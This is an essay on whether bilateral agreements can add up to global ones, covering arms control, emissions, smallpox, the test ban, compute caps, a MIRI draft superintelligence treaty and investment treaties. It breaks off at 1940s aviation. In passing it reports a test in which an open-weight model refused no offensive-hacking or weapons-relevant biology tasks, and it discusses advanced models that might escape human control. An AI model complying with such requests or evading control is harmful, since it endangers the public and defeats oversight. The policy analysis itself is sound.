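In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link. In 1972 they signed an accord on incidents at sea, which required their warships to keep clear of each other and not to stage mock attacks. Both agreements made an accidental war between the two less likely, whether or not France or China had similar agreements. A third state could still start a crisis, but that would make the hotline more useful.

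Britain signed its own incidents-at-sea agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and several other NATO members followed. None of them had to wait for the rest. If AI helps two navies agree on such rules sooner, or agree on better ones, they benefit at once.

### Emission cuts and free riders

When one country cuts its emissions, every country benefits, including those that do nothing. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries would join an agreement that no outside authority can enforce. In both of his models, including one where countries meet repeatedly, such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

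He works through an example in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Ten identical countries each have the net benefit

B = 10Q − 0.125q²

Here, Q is the total cut by all ten countries and q is the country's own cut. Each extra unit a country cuts brings it 10 and costs it 0.25 × q, so a country acting alone stops at 40. Two countries that maximize their combined benefit gain 20 from each unit, so each stops at 80. If all ten did this together, each would stop at 400.

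| Countries that sign | Cut by each signer | Benefit to each signer | Benefit to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

In Barrett's model of ten countries, a deal between two of them raises the total payoff by 6,800, but the two signers get only 400 of this and the other eight get 6,400. A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or stays out, and Barrett assumes it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three members. It achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would add.

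This model allows only one coalition. Caparrós and Finus's *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology* lists the choice between one coalition and several among the features that may affect the result, and here it does. If the ten countries formed five separate pairs, each country would cut 80 and the total would be 72,000, which is more than the coalition of three achieves. But bilateral deals can go no further, however many a country signs, because once two countries have reached 80, another unit from each would bring each of them 20 and cost each slightly more than 20. Pairs therefore get about 21% of the possible gain.

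Even that depends on outsiders not reacting. When both signers of a bilateral deal go from 40 to 80, each pays an extra 600 and gains 800. If a quarter of the cut were offset, for example because factories moved abroad, each would gain only 600 and the deal would be worth nothing to them.

The number of members depends on the form of the costs and benefits. In one version, where the benefit of each further cut shrinks as the total grows, anywhere from none to all of the countries may sign. But according to the FAO report, when the number of countries is large, many sign only if full cooperation would add very little. Such an agreement holds together because the remaining members cut less when one leaves. If there are many members, one departure hardly affects the others, so they have no reason to reduce their own cuts by much, and the threat is too weak to keep anyone in.

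*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds no fixed limit on the size of a fully cooperative group. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with three countries or succeed with 200. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieves much. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, and Barrett asks whether they achieved full cooperation or just agreed to do what they would have done anyway.

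Real countries differ, and those that gain most from a cut have more reason to join, which helps explain how a coalition could start. Including these differences makes the model much harder to solve and can give it more than one stable outcome.

### Smallpox

Disease eradication is a weakest-link problem, since the country that does least determines whether the disease survives. While smallpox survived anywhere, any country could catch it again. Yugoslavia had an outbreak in 1972, more than 40 years after its previous case, when a pilgrim brought the virus back from Iraq. The World Health Organization had stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

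Two neighbors that vaccinated together still had fewer cases than before, so a pair could get part of the benefit on its own. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, describe a similar mix for Covid-19. Each national vaccination program limits the spread of existing variants to other countries and makes new variants less likely to emerge.

Free riding is less of a problem here than with emissions. Caparrós and Finus show that if all countries are alike, they don't need an agreement in a weakest-link problem, because each already wants to do as much as the others. When countries differ, the one with the least to gain holds the others back. A stable agreement can raise the level of effort above what that country would choose alone, but only with well-designed payments.

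Suppose a vaccination campaign costs the last infected country 8 and is worth 5 to it, while 19 other countries would gain 2 each. The infected country would refuse on its own, but the others could persuade it by paying 4 between them. None of them alone would pay 4 for a gain of 2, though, and each would prefer the rest to pay. Barrett similarly argues that paying tropical countries to protect their forests invites free riding over the payments.

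Some countries had enough reason to pay for the campaign against smallpox. The Soviet Union donated huge amounts of vaccine, and the United States supported the campaign in West and Central Africa.

### A treaty with 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 180 days after every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The annex lists 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats negotiated the treaty. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 35 of them as having ratified.

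The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. A joint declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs regrets such a withdrawal and urges the nine to ratify.

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). This brought the treaty no closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify it first. Nine of those 44 have not ratified, and a bilateral deal in which China and India did so together would still leave seven.

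But only the treaty's legal force and the on-site inspections that depend on it are all-or-nothing. States can refrain from testing without the treaty in force, and nearly all do. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a medical group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that all signatories are complying and that a moratorium on testing has held. North Korea, which never signed, is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

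Restraint in nuclear testing depends heavily on third states. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting tests, which both countries deny. The UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could lead other states to test. Two nuclear powers could promise each other not to test, but either might break that promise if a third power started.

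Negotiators chose to require ratification by all 44 states, whereas the conditions for eradicating smallpox follow from how the virus spreads. An earlier treaty, in 1963, banned nuclear tests above ground, underwater and in space, and it could take effect once the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ratified it. France and China stayed out and continued to test in the atmosphere, but the treaty still ended most such tests. Under the 44-state rule, no state on the list has to accept a binding ban while a rival on the list remains free to test, but any of them can block the treaty for everyone.

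### Large groups and pairs in the laboratory

Even people who all want the same result may fail to reach it together. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested this in 1990, and Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes what they did. In each round, players chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. A player's payoff in dollars was

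0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. As in other weakest-link problems, a player could not earn more by free riding when everyone else chose 7.

The groups of 14 to 16 people still did badly, with 72% of players dropping to the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the researchers made effort free, 84% chose the highest level immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round, so the players understood the game well enough. When effort cost money again, 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds.

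The researchers then split some of the same people into pairs. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of the players reached the highest effort within seven rounds, even though they had just seen a large group fail. When players got a new partner each round, their choices showed no clear trend. Having only two players was therefore not enough, and the lasting relationship probably mattered too. Norway and the UK, which negotiate over fish every year, are more like the fixed pairs.

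A simple calculation suggests why group size matters. If the others will either all choose 7 or include someone who chooses 1, a player gains from choosing 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that they all choose 7. A single partner therefore has to be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 15 others deciding independently has to be more than 95% likely to do so.

The low level of free riding that Harrison and Hirshleifer found in weakest-link games may therefore not carry over to large treaties. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt cite the Harrison and Hirshleifer experiment as evidence from two-player games, and even those players made only partial progress toward the best result when they chose simultaneously instead of one after another. Group size seems to matter well below 14 players, since Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of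 six. An all-or-nothing agreement fails if any state refuses, and this may make states more willing to join when there are three of them but not when there are 44.

### Promises and uncertain thresholds

Carlsson and colleagues allowed people limited communication first. They put students in groups of ten, gave each student 20 tokens and asked how many they would contribute to a common pool. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. In the weakest-link version, each member had to contribute at least 15 tokens. In the sum version, the group needed 150 tokens in total, so some members could make up for others. Other groups faced an uncertain threshold, which could fall anywhere from 10 to 20 tokens per person, or from 100 to 200 in total.

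The students first decided without communicating. Then the researchers formed new groups, whose members saw one another's non-binding pledges and proposals before deciding again. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known threshold | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link, uncertain threshold | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, known threshold | 30% | 60% |
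| Sum, uncertain threshold | 37% | 50% |

In an experiment with students, nonbinding pledges tripled the success rate when everyone had to contribute and knew how much was enough. The pledges helped much less when nobody knew the threshold. In that case, 5% of the students contributed nothing even after the pledges. If one person in 20 does this, a pair has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of ten has about a 40% chance. In the experiment, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because at least one member gave less than the lowest possible threshold.

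There were only about ten groups of each kind, so the exact percentages could easily have come out differently. The results for the sum version also conflict with earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which an uncertain threshold cut the success rate from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their students may have done better because they mostly kept their pledges, unlike participants in the earlier studies.

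### What better negotiation could change

AI has the most to offer when states want the same result but doubt that the others will do their part. An AI mediator could privately ask each of the nine states that still need to ratify the test ban whether it would do so if the other eight did. If all nine said yes, the mediator would announce this, and each could ratify without fear of being the only one. But this would work only if all nine accepted the same mediator. Mediation could start smaller, with India and Pakistan. Pakistan's decision probably depends on India's, so a mediator for those two might bring both closer to ratifying, though India would still consider what China does.

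The laboratory groups had an advantage over these nine states because every player was better off if the group succeeded. If a government wants to keep the option of testing, more trust in the other states won't solve the problem.

AI might also help by reducing uncertainty about how much is enough. In another version of Carlsson and colleagues' weakest-link game, the threshold could only be 14, 15 or 16 tokens, and the groups had a 46% chance of success instead of 15%. Better forecasts could similarly narrow the range for a shared limit whose safe level is unknown, such as a limit on AI computing power.

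Talking does less to prevent free riding. In Barrett's example, the fourth country still gets 5,600 if it joins and 6,200 if it stays out, however well the mediator explains the benefits. The other members can't simply buy its cooperation, because each of the four could get 6,200 by leaving. Keeping all four in would take 24,800, but together they get only 22,400. A large enough penalty for leaving would solve the problem, but no court can impose one on a sovereign state.

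An AI mediator might notice that the other six countries could cover the missing 2,400 by paying 400 each, since each gains 2,400 when the fourth country joins. But each would prefer the other five to pay. The mediator could try to prevent this by making the offer void unless all six contributed, so that a country that refused would give up a net gain of 2,000. But if one refused anyway, the other five would still do better by paying 480 each than by letting the deal fail, and the country that refused could expect them to do so.

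## Can a global limit on AI computing power be built from bilateral deals?

States could cap the total computing power that everyone uses for AI, or cap what any developer uses in a single training run, the long computation that produces a new model. A cap on the total is easier to build from bilateral deals because each state's cuts add to the others', as with emissions, minus any computing that moves elsewhere. But a single state that stays out can defeat a cap on training runs by allowing a larger one, just as a single state that failed to eliminate smallpox could have prevented its eradication worldwide.

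### Limiting the total

Suppose two states have 80% of the world's AI computing power and agree to halve theirs. This removes 40% of the world total, but some of the work moves. A company that can't expand in either state may rent a data center in a third, and the chips that the two no longer buy become cheaper for everyone else. Economists call this leakage, the share of a restricted activity that reappears among states outside the restriction. If leakage is 30%, outsiders add back 12 of the 40 percentage points, and the world total falls by 28%:

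Fall in world total = 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28

The table sets the world total before the deal at 100.

| Leakage | The two signers | Everyone else | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 30% | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| 60% | 40 | 44 | 84 |
| 100% | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A global limit on AI computing power can largely be built from bilateral deals, because a deal between two states lowers the world total unless it causes other states to add as much computing power as the pair gives up. Such a deal has the same free-rider problem as a bilateral deal on emissions, since other states benefit from the limit without having to restrict themselves.

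Leakage also depends on which states have signed. Suppose one state has 60% of the world's computing power and the other has 20%. If only the larger state halved its computing power, perhaps half of the cut would reappear elsewhere, much of it in the other state's data centers, and the world total would fall by only 15%. If only the smaller state halved its computing power, with the same rate of leakage, the total would fall by 5%. If both did so under a deal, the total would fall by 28%, rather than the 20% expected from adding the separate reductions, because neither state could take over the work the other gave up.

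The 80% is an assumption, and the real share may be higher. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. With those shares, the same deal would lower the world total by 31.5%. But they estimated that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in early 2025, and companies have added a lot of capacity since then.

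Figures like these also show where the machines are but not who uses them, and Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A treaty that counted only machines on a state's own soil would miss the computing power its companies rent abroad.

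### Limiting the largest run

A limit on the largest run is meant to stop anyone from training a model that is too dangerous to exist. Suppose five developers, each in a different state, are working toward such a model, and each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If n of them carry on, the overall risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Developers still going | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 90% chance |
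|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 97% | 99.999% |
| 4 | 34% | 94% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 27% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% | 99% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each of five developers has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a deal between two states lowers the overall risk from 41% to 27%, which is well worth having even if nobody else joins. If each has a 90% chance, the same deal lowers the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The risk is still 90% after four developers have stopped, and is removed only when the fifth stops too. So a limit on the largest run can be separable or close to all-or-nothing, depending on how dangerous each remaining developer is.

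People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to value a partial deal than people who are very worried. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Five equal and independent developers would produce that total risk if each had about a 2% chance of causing extinction. Each developer that stopped would then reduce the total by about 2 percentage points, so the benefits of bilateral deals would add up almost exactly.

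But the risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody can control a sufficiently advanced model built with current methods, and a 90% chance that everybody can. The overall risk is then 10% whether five developers carry on or only one does, so stopping four of them doesn't reduce it. The more the danger comes from methods that all developers share, the less it helps to stop only some of them. If the danger comes mainly from carelessness at particular companies, deals with those companies' governments can achieve more.

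The risk also depends on which developers stop. If two careful developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and three reckless ones each have a 20% chance, the overall risk is 54%. If the two careful ones stop, it falls to 49%. If two of the reckless ones stop instead, it falls to 28%. Unfortunately, the careful developers are probably the easiest to persuade to stop.

A limit on total computing power could even undermine a limit on the largest training run. In the example with 30% leakage, the outsiders' computing power grows by 60%, from 20 to 32. If a single developer got most of this, it might train a larger model than before, even though the world total fell by 28%.

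### Why two states might be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone.

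Two states might be able to enforce this worldwide because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Under the draft, inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing ones, for example by watching for unusual power consumption.

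Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the banned level:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

The two governments could also put pressure on other states. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctioning those that still refuse. They believe a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or hold them back if the coalition was worried enough about superintelligence.

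Even without such pressure, a bilateral deal would delay frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A pause by China alone would not delay the frontier, because American companies are ahead. By this estimate, the two countries would gain roughly 18 months more by pausing together than by acting separately.

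The value of the extra time depends on how governments and researchers use it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's best models to superintelligence, so an outsider that caught up with those models might still need years to build anything catastrophic.

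Even if this works, the deal would hardly be bilateral in the way the herring swap is, since Norway and the UK can swap quotas without stopping anyone else from doing so. The United States and China would have to restrict what every other country may build, and those countries would lose some of AI's benefits without having agreed to the deal. A full account of its effect on third parties would include both that loss and any reduction in the risk they face.

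### What outsiders could still do

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. They put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the threshold for the proposed ban. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model without breaking the ban after about 15 months, and without needing approval after a little over five years.

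Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the average rate. A limit on computing power might slow such discoveries, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But AI systems that do research could speed up such discoveries.

For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts research, which is much harder for two states to do on everyone's behalf. A handful of factories make the world's advanced chips, but the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the right skills can work wherever they like. If one of them publishes a better training method in a country that hasn't signed, the method becomes available everywhere.

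Smuggling could ruin a limit on the largest run, even though it hardly matters for a limit on total computing power. At 2025 prices, 1,600 H100s cost about $50 million. If someone smuggled that many out of the monitored system, the chips would be a tiny share of the world's computing power, but they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, or one ten times larger in about ten weeks.

The two signers could also cheat. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they don't think declarations by each side would be enough. They list secret projects by states in the agreement as a threat, along with countries outside it.

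Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that training produced. A treaty can stop new releases but can't recall copies that people already have. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology that could also be used to make weapons, and the model refused none of the tasks. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that a later version, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

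Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States and four English-speaking allies) that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. A bilateral limit on training would come too late to prevent that danger, but it could still matter for models more dangerous than any now available to download.

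### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its general index of model capability. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

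The lag seems to be longer in hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

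The measured lag also depends on the test. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, on purpose or not, so followers probably look closer to the leaders on those tests than they are.

All of these figures measure how soon somebody can download a model about as good as today's best closed one. They don't measure how soon a third country could train such a model itself, and they leave out models that companies have built but not released. They also compare open models with closed ones, rather than outsiders with a US-Chinese coalition. GLM and DeepSeek both come from China, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would bind their developers too.

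If the two countries stopped all large training runs, anyone could still download a model four to seven months behind the frontier, but the best source of further releases would be gone. Other countries would then have to train their own, and the relevant estimate of the delay is MIRI's, a couple of years. That estimate is a year old and rests on a judgment about who comes next, so it could be wrong by a lot. The delay might be shorter because outsiders could start from the downloaded models and improve them, or longer because they could no longer copy new methods from the leaders.

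### Who would have to join

MIRI's draft agreement needs only two states to start, the United States and China. They would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, for instance if a threshold turns out to be too high. But they hold that a halt must extend to every country to be effective, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

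Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would start with a larger group, made up of the United States, China and every other country that can manufacture advanced chips. They would create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Owners of large computing facilities would report their use to it, and eventually the hardware would send reports too. The agency and the member states would then agree on limits that would be legally binding in each state.

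| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The United States and China | Those two and all other makers of advanced chips |
| Who joins later | Ideally every country | As many countries as possible |
| What happens to countries that stay out | Export controls, then sanctions, and disruption of dangerous projects if necessary | Export controls on high-end hardware |
| Response to better algorithms | Restrict the research | Lower the limit |

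Aguirre's starting group would control the supply of chips from the first day, whereas MIRI's two states would depend on others to control it. But his group would be hard to assemble. Taiwan is the most important chip maker, and China is unlikely to sign a treaty with Taiwan as a separate state because it regards Taiwan as part of China. The group also seems to leave out the Netherlands, which makes the machines used in advanced chip factories but not the chips.

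Lowering the limit is easier to negotiate than a ban on research, but it can't work forever. If the limit started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year, after a little over three years it would reach about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor such machines.

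An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Both treaties took effect before every state had joined. The nuclear treaty did so in 1970, when the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others had ratified it, and France and China joined only in 1992. That precedent is encouraging if it is acceptable for a few states to stay out, but France and China already had nuclear weapons and kept them.

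### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two states that both proposals put first, have agreed on much more modest measures. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts are the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

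The American and Chinese versions have almost identical wording on AI, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it "AI". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use the American term. The Chinese list gives figures for tariff cuts ($30 billion) and pandas (two), but none for computing power.

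According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it's not clear which incidents would lead either side to use the channel, or what that side would have to disclose. Still, like the hotline of 1963, the channel needs only two states to be useful. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum can also be agreed separately, because it too needs only two states to be useful.

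Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second.

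The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this military agreement, only Xi's more general view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work. Such a promise is hard to check, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily tell whether an officer really considered a decision or just approved it.

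Neither meeting produced a limit on computing power, and neither did the Paris Call that some other states signed in November. American reluctance seems to be a bigger obstacle than third states. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Scher and colleagues concede that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead, which Trump wants to preserve.

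The United States restricts China's access to computing power but does not restrict its own. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get with a license is the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was still open after the November meeting. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, it will depend less on foreign suppliers, and those monitoring a later treaty will have one more supply chain to track.

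The United States and China might be able to agree on a package of trades if both came to want a limit. For example, the United States could license exports of better chips to China in return for inspections that show where the chips are and what they are used for. An AI mediator could search for such trades. Scher and colleagues share the worry that inspections would leak secrets, which a confidential AI auditor might ease. But the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies that the limit would restrict, so Beijing would be unlikely to trust a mediator built on Claude or GPT, or Washington one built on DeepSeek.

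## Do bilateral agreements add up to wider ones or stand in their way?

A limit on AI computing power that Washington and Beijing began on their own would still need most other countries to follow. Governments have some experience with this in investment, air travel and trade, where they signed hundreds or thousands of bilateral deals while they could not reach a single agreement among all of them. The trade deals did grow into wider agreements, but the investment deals mostly stayed bilateral.

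### Thousands of investment treaties

West Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959. In such a treaty, each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Most also let investors take the host government to arbitration. According to *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (Guzman 1998; LDCs are less developed countries), there were 1,010 such treaties in July 1996.

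Meanwhile, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was trying to replace this patchwork with one treaty, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. The talks began in 1995, missed a deadline in April 1998 and collapsed later that year. States kept signing bilateral treaties. By the end of 2024 there were 2,843, plus 480 broader economic agreements with investment provisions, according to the *IIA Issues Note* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. At least 2,625 of these 3,323 agreements were in force. States concluded another 44 in 2025, nearly half of them broad economic agreements, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026).

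The 193 members of the UN form 18,528 pairs, so even this network of 2,843 treaties would cover only about 15% of them if each treaty joined a different pair. But many of the pairs without a treaty have little investment to protect, so the treaties probably cover a larger share of investment than of pairs.

The bilateral treaties probably did little to defeat the multilateral one, since the OECD's members had few such treaties with one another. Most are between a rich country and a poorer one. But the bilateral treaties didn't grow into a common system either. Vandevelde (1998) argued that their sudden spread reflected a brief overlap of national interests, though it looked like a triumph of liberal economics. In his view, states would have to change the treaties substantially to get the liberal investment regime the treaties seemed to promise.

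Old bilateral agreements are also hard to get rid of. Of the 1,463 arbitration cases that investors had brought against states by the end of 2025, 76% relied on agreements from before 2000. Governments have since changed what they put in these agreements, and only 62% of those signed from 2021 to 2025 protect investors, compared with 98% of those signed up to 2010. But UNCTAD found that most agreements concluded in 2024 coexist with older ones, which investors can often still use. If a government had 60 treaties, an AI model could draft revisions to all of them in an afternoon, but the government would still need each partner to agree.

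### Did the treaties bring investment?

Poorer countries signed investment treaties mainly to attract foreign investors, but the average effect on investment seems to have been tiny. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2021), in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and found an effect so small that it could be considered zero. They don't rule out a benefit that current methods are too imprecise to detect. Bellak (2015), in *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements*, also found no effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

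An average over all treaties may hide the ones that work. *A Granular Approach to the Effects of Bilateral Investment Treaties* (Desbordes) found a large increase in investment from treaties that give investors access to arbitration. *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?* (Walter, 2017) scored the dispute-settlement terms of 1,676 treaties and found that stronger terms were associated with more investment. But governments that accept strong terms may also be opening their economies in other ways, which would attract investors even without the treaties.

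A treaty may have a real effect on the two states that sign it without producing a gain for the world. Suppose two host countries each receive 10 units of investment. One signs a treaty, and a company moves 2 units there from the other. Comparing the pair of states that has a treaty with the pair that doesn't now shows a gap of 4 units (12 against 8), although total investment hasn't changed. Counting signed deals is an even worse measure, because if AI doubled the number of such treaties, it might add almost nothing to total investment.

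### Signing alone what they had refused together

Guzman asks why developing countries signed bilateral investment treaties. In 1938, after Mexico had taken over American-owned land and oil properties, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull demanded "prompt, adequate, and effective" payment, a standard that became known as the Hull Rule. After decolonization, developing countries fought the rule at the UN, and by the mid-1970s it was no longer part of customary international law. Yet during the same years, many of them signed treaties that gave investors more protection than the Hull Rule had.

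Guzman attributes this to competition. A single country that can make binding promises draws investment away from similar countries, so it gains by signing. But once they all sign, none has an advantage, and each has given up some of its power to demand taxes, jobs or technology from investors. The table uses invented figures to show how this could work with ten similar host countries.

| What happens | Investment one host gets | What it keeps per unit | Its gain |
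|---|---|---|---|
| No host signs | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| It alone signs | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Only the other nine sign | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All ten sign | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Each host does better by signing, whatever the others do, yet when all ten sign, each ends up with 10 instead of 18. If every unit of investment creates 3 in total, the overall benefit still rises from 270 to 300, but the hosts' share falls from 180 to 100 and investors get the rest. Guzman similarly thinks the real treaties increase global efficiency but probably make developing countries as a group worse off.

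Montt (2007), in *The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem*, rejects this account and explains the spread of the treaties by network effects, in which a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, as a common language does. If Guzman is right, AI tools that help rich countries and single hosts sign faster would speed up a competition that leaves the hosts worse off, and the hosts would gain more from AI that helped them bargain as a bloc. If Montt is right, each new treaty may make the existing ones more useful, and the pair-by-pair formula would understate the benefit.

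The near-zero estimates of the treaties' effect fit Guzman's account fairly well, because an advantage over rivals disappears once the rivals have it too. They also fit a simpler explanation, that investors hardly consider treaties when they choose where to build.

### Who may fly where

In 1944, delegates from 52 states met in Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. They agreed on a framework for technical rules and on an organization to develop them, but not on who could fly which commercial routes. The United States wanted few restrictions, while Britain wanted to limit how many flights each side could offer. In 1946, the two countries settled the question for themselves in Bermuda, and many other pairs of states used their agreement as a model.

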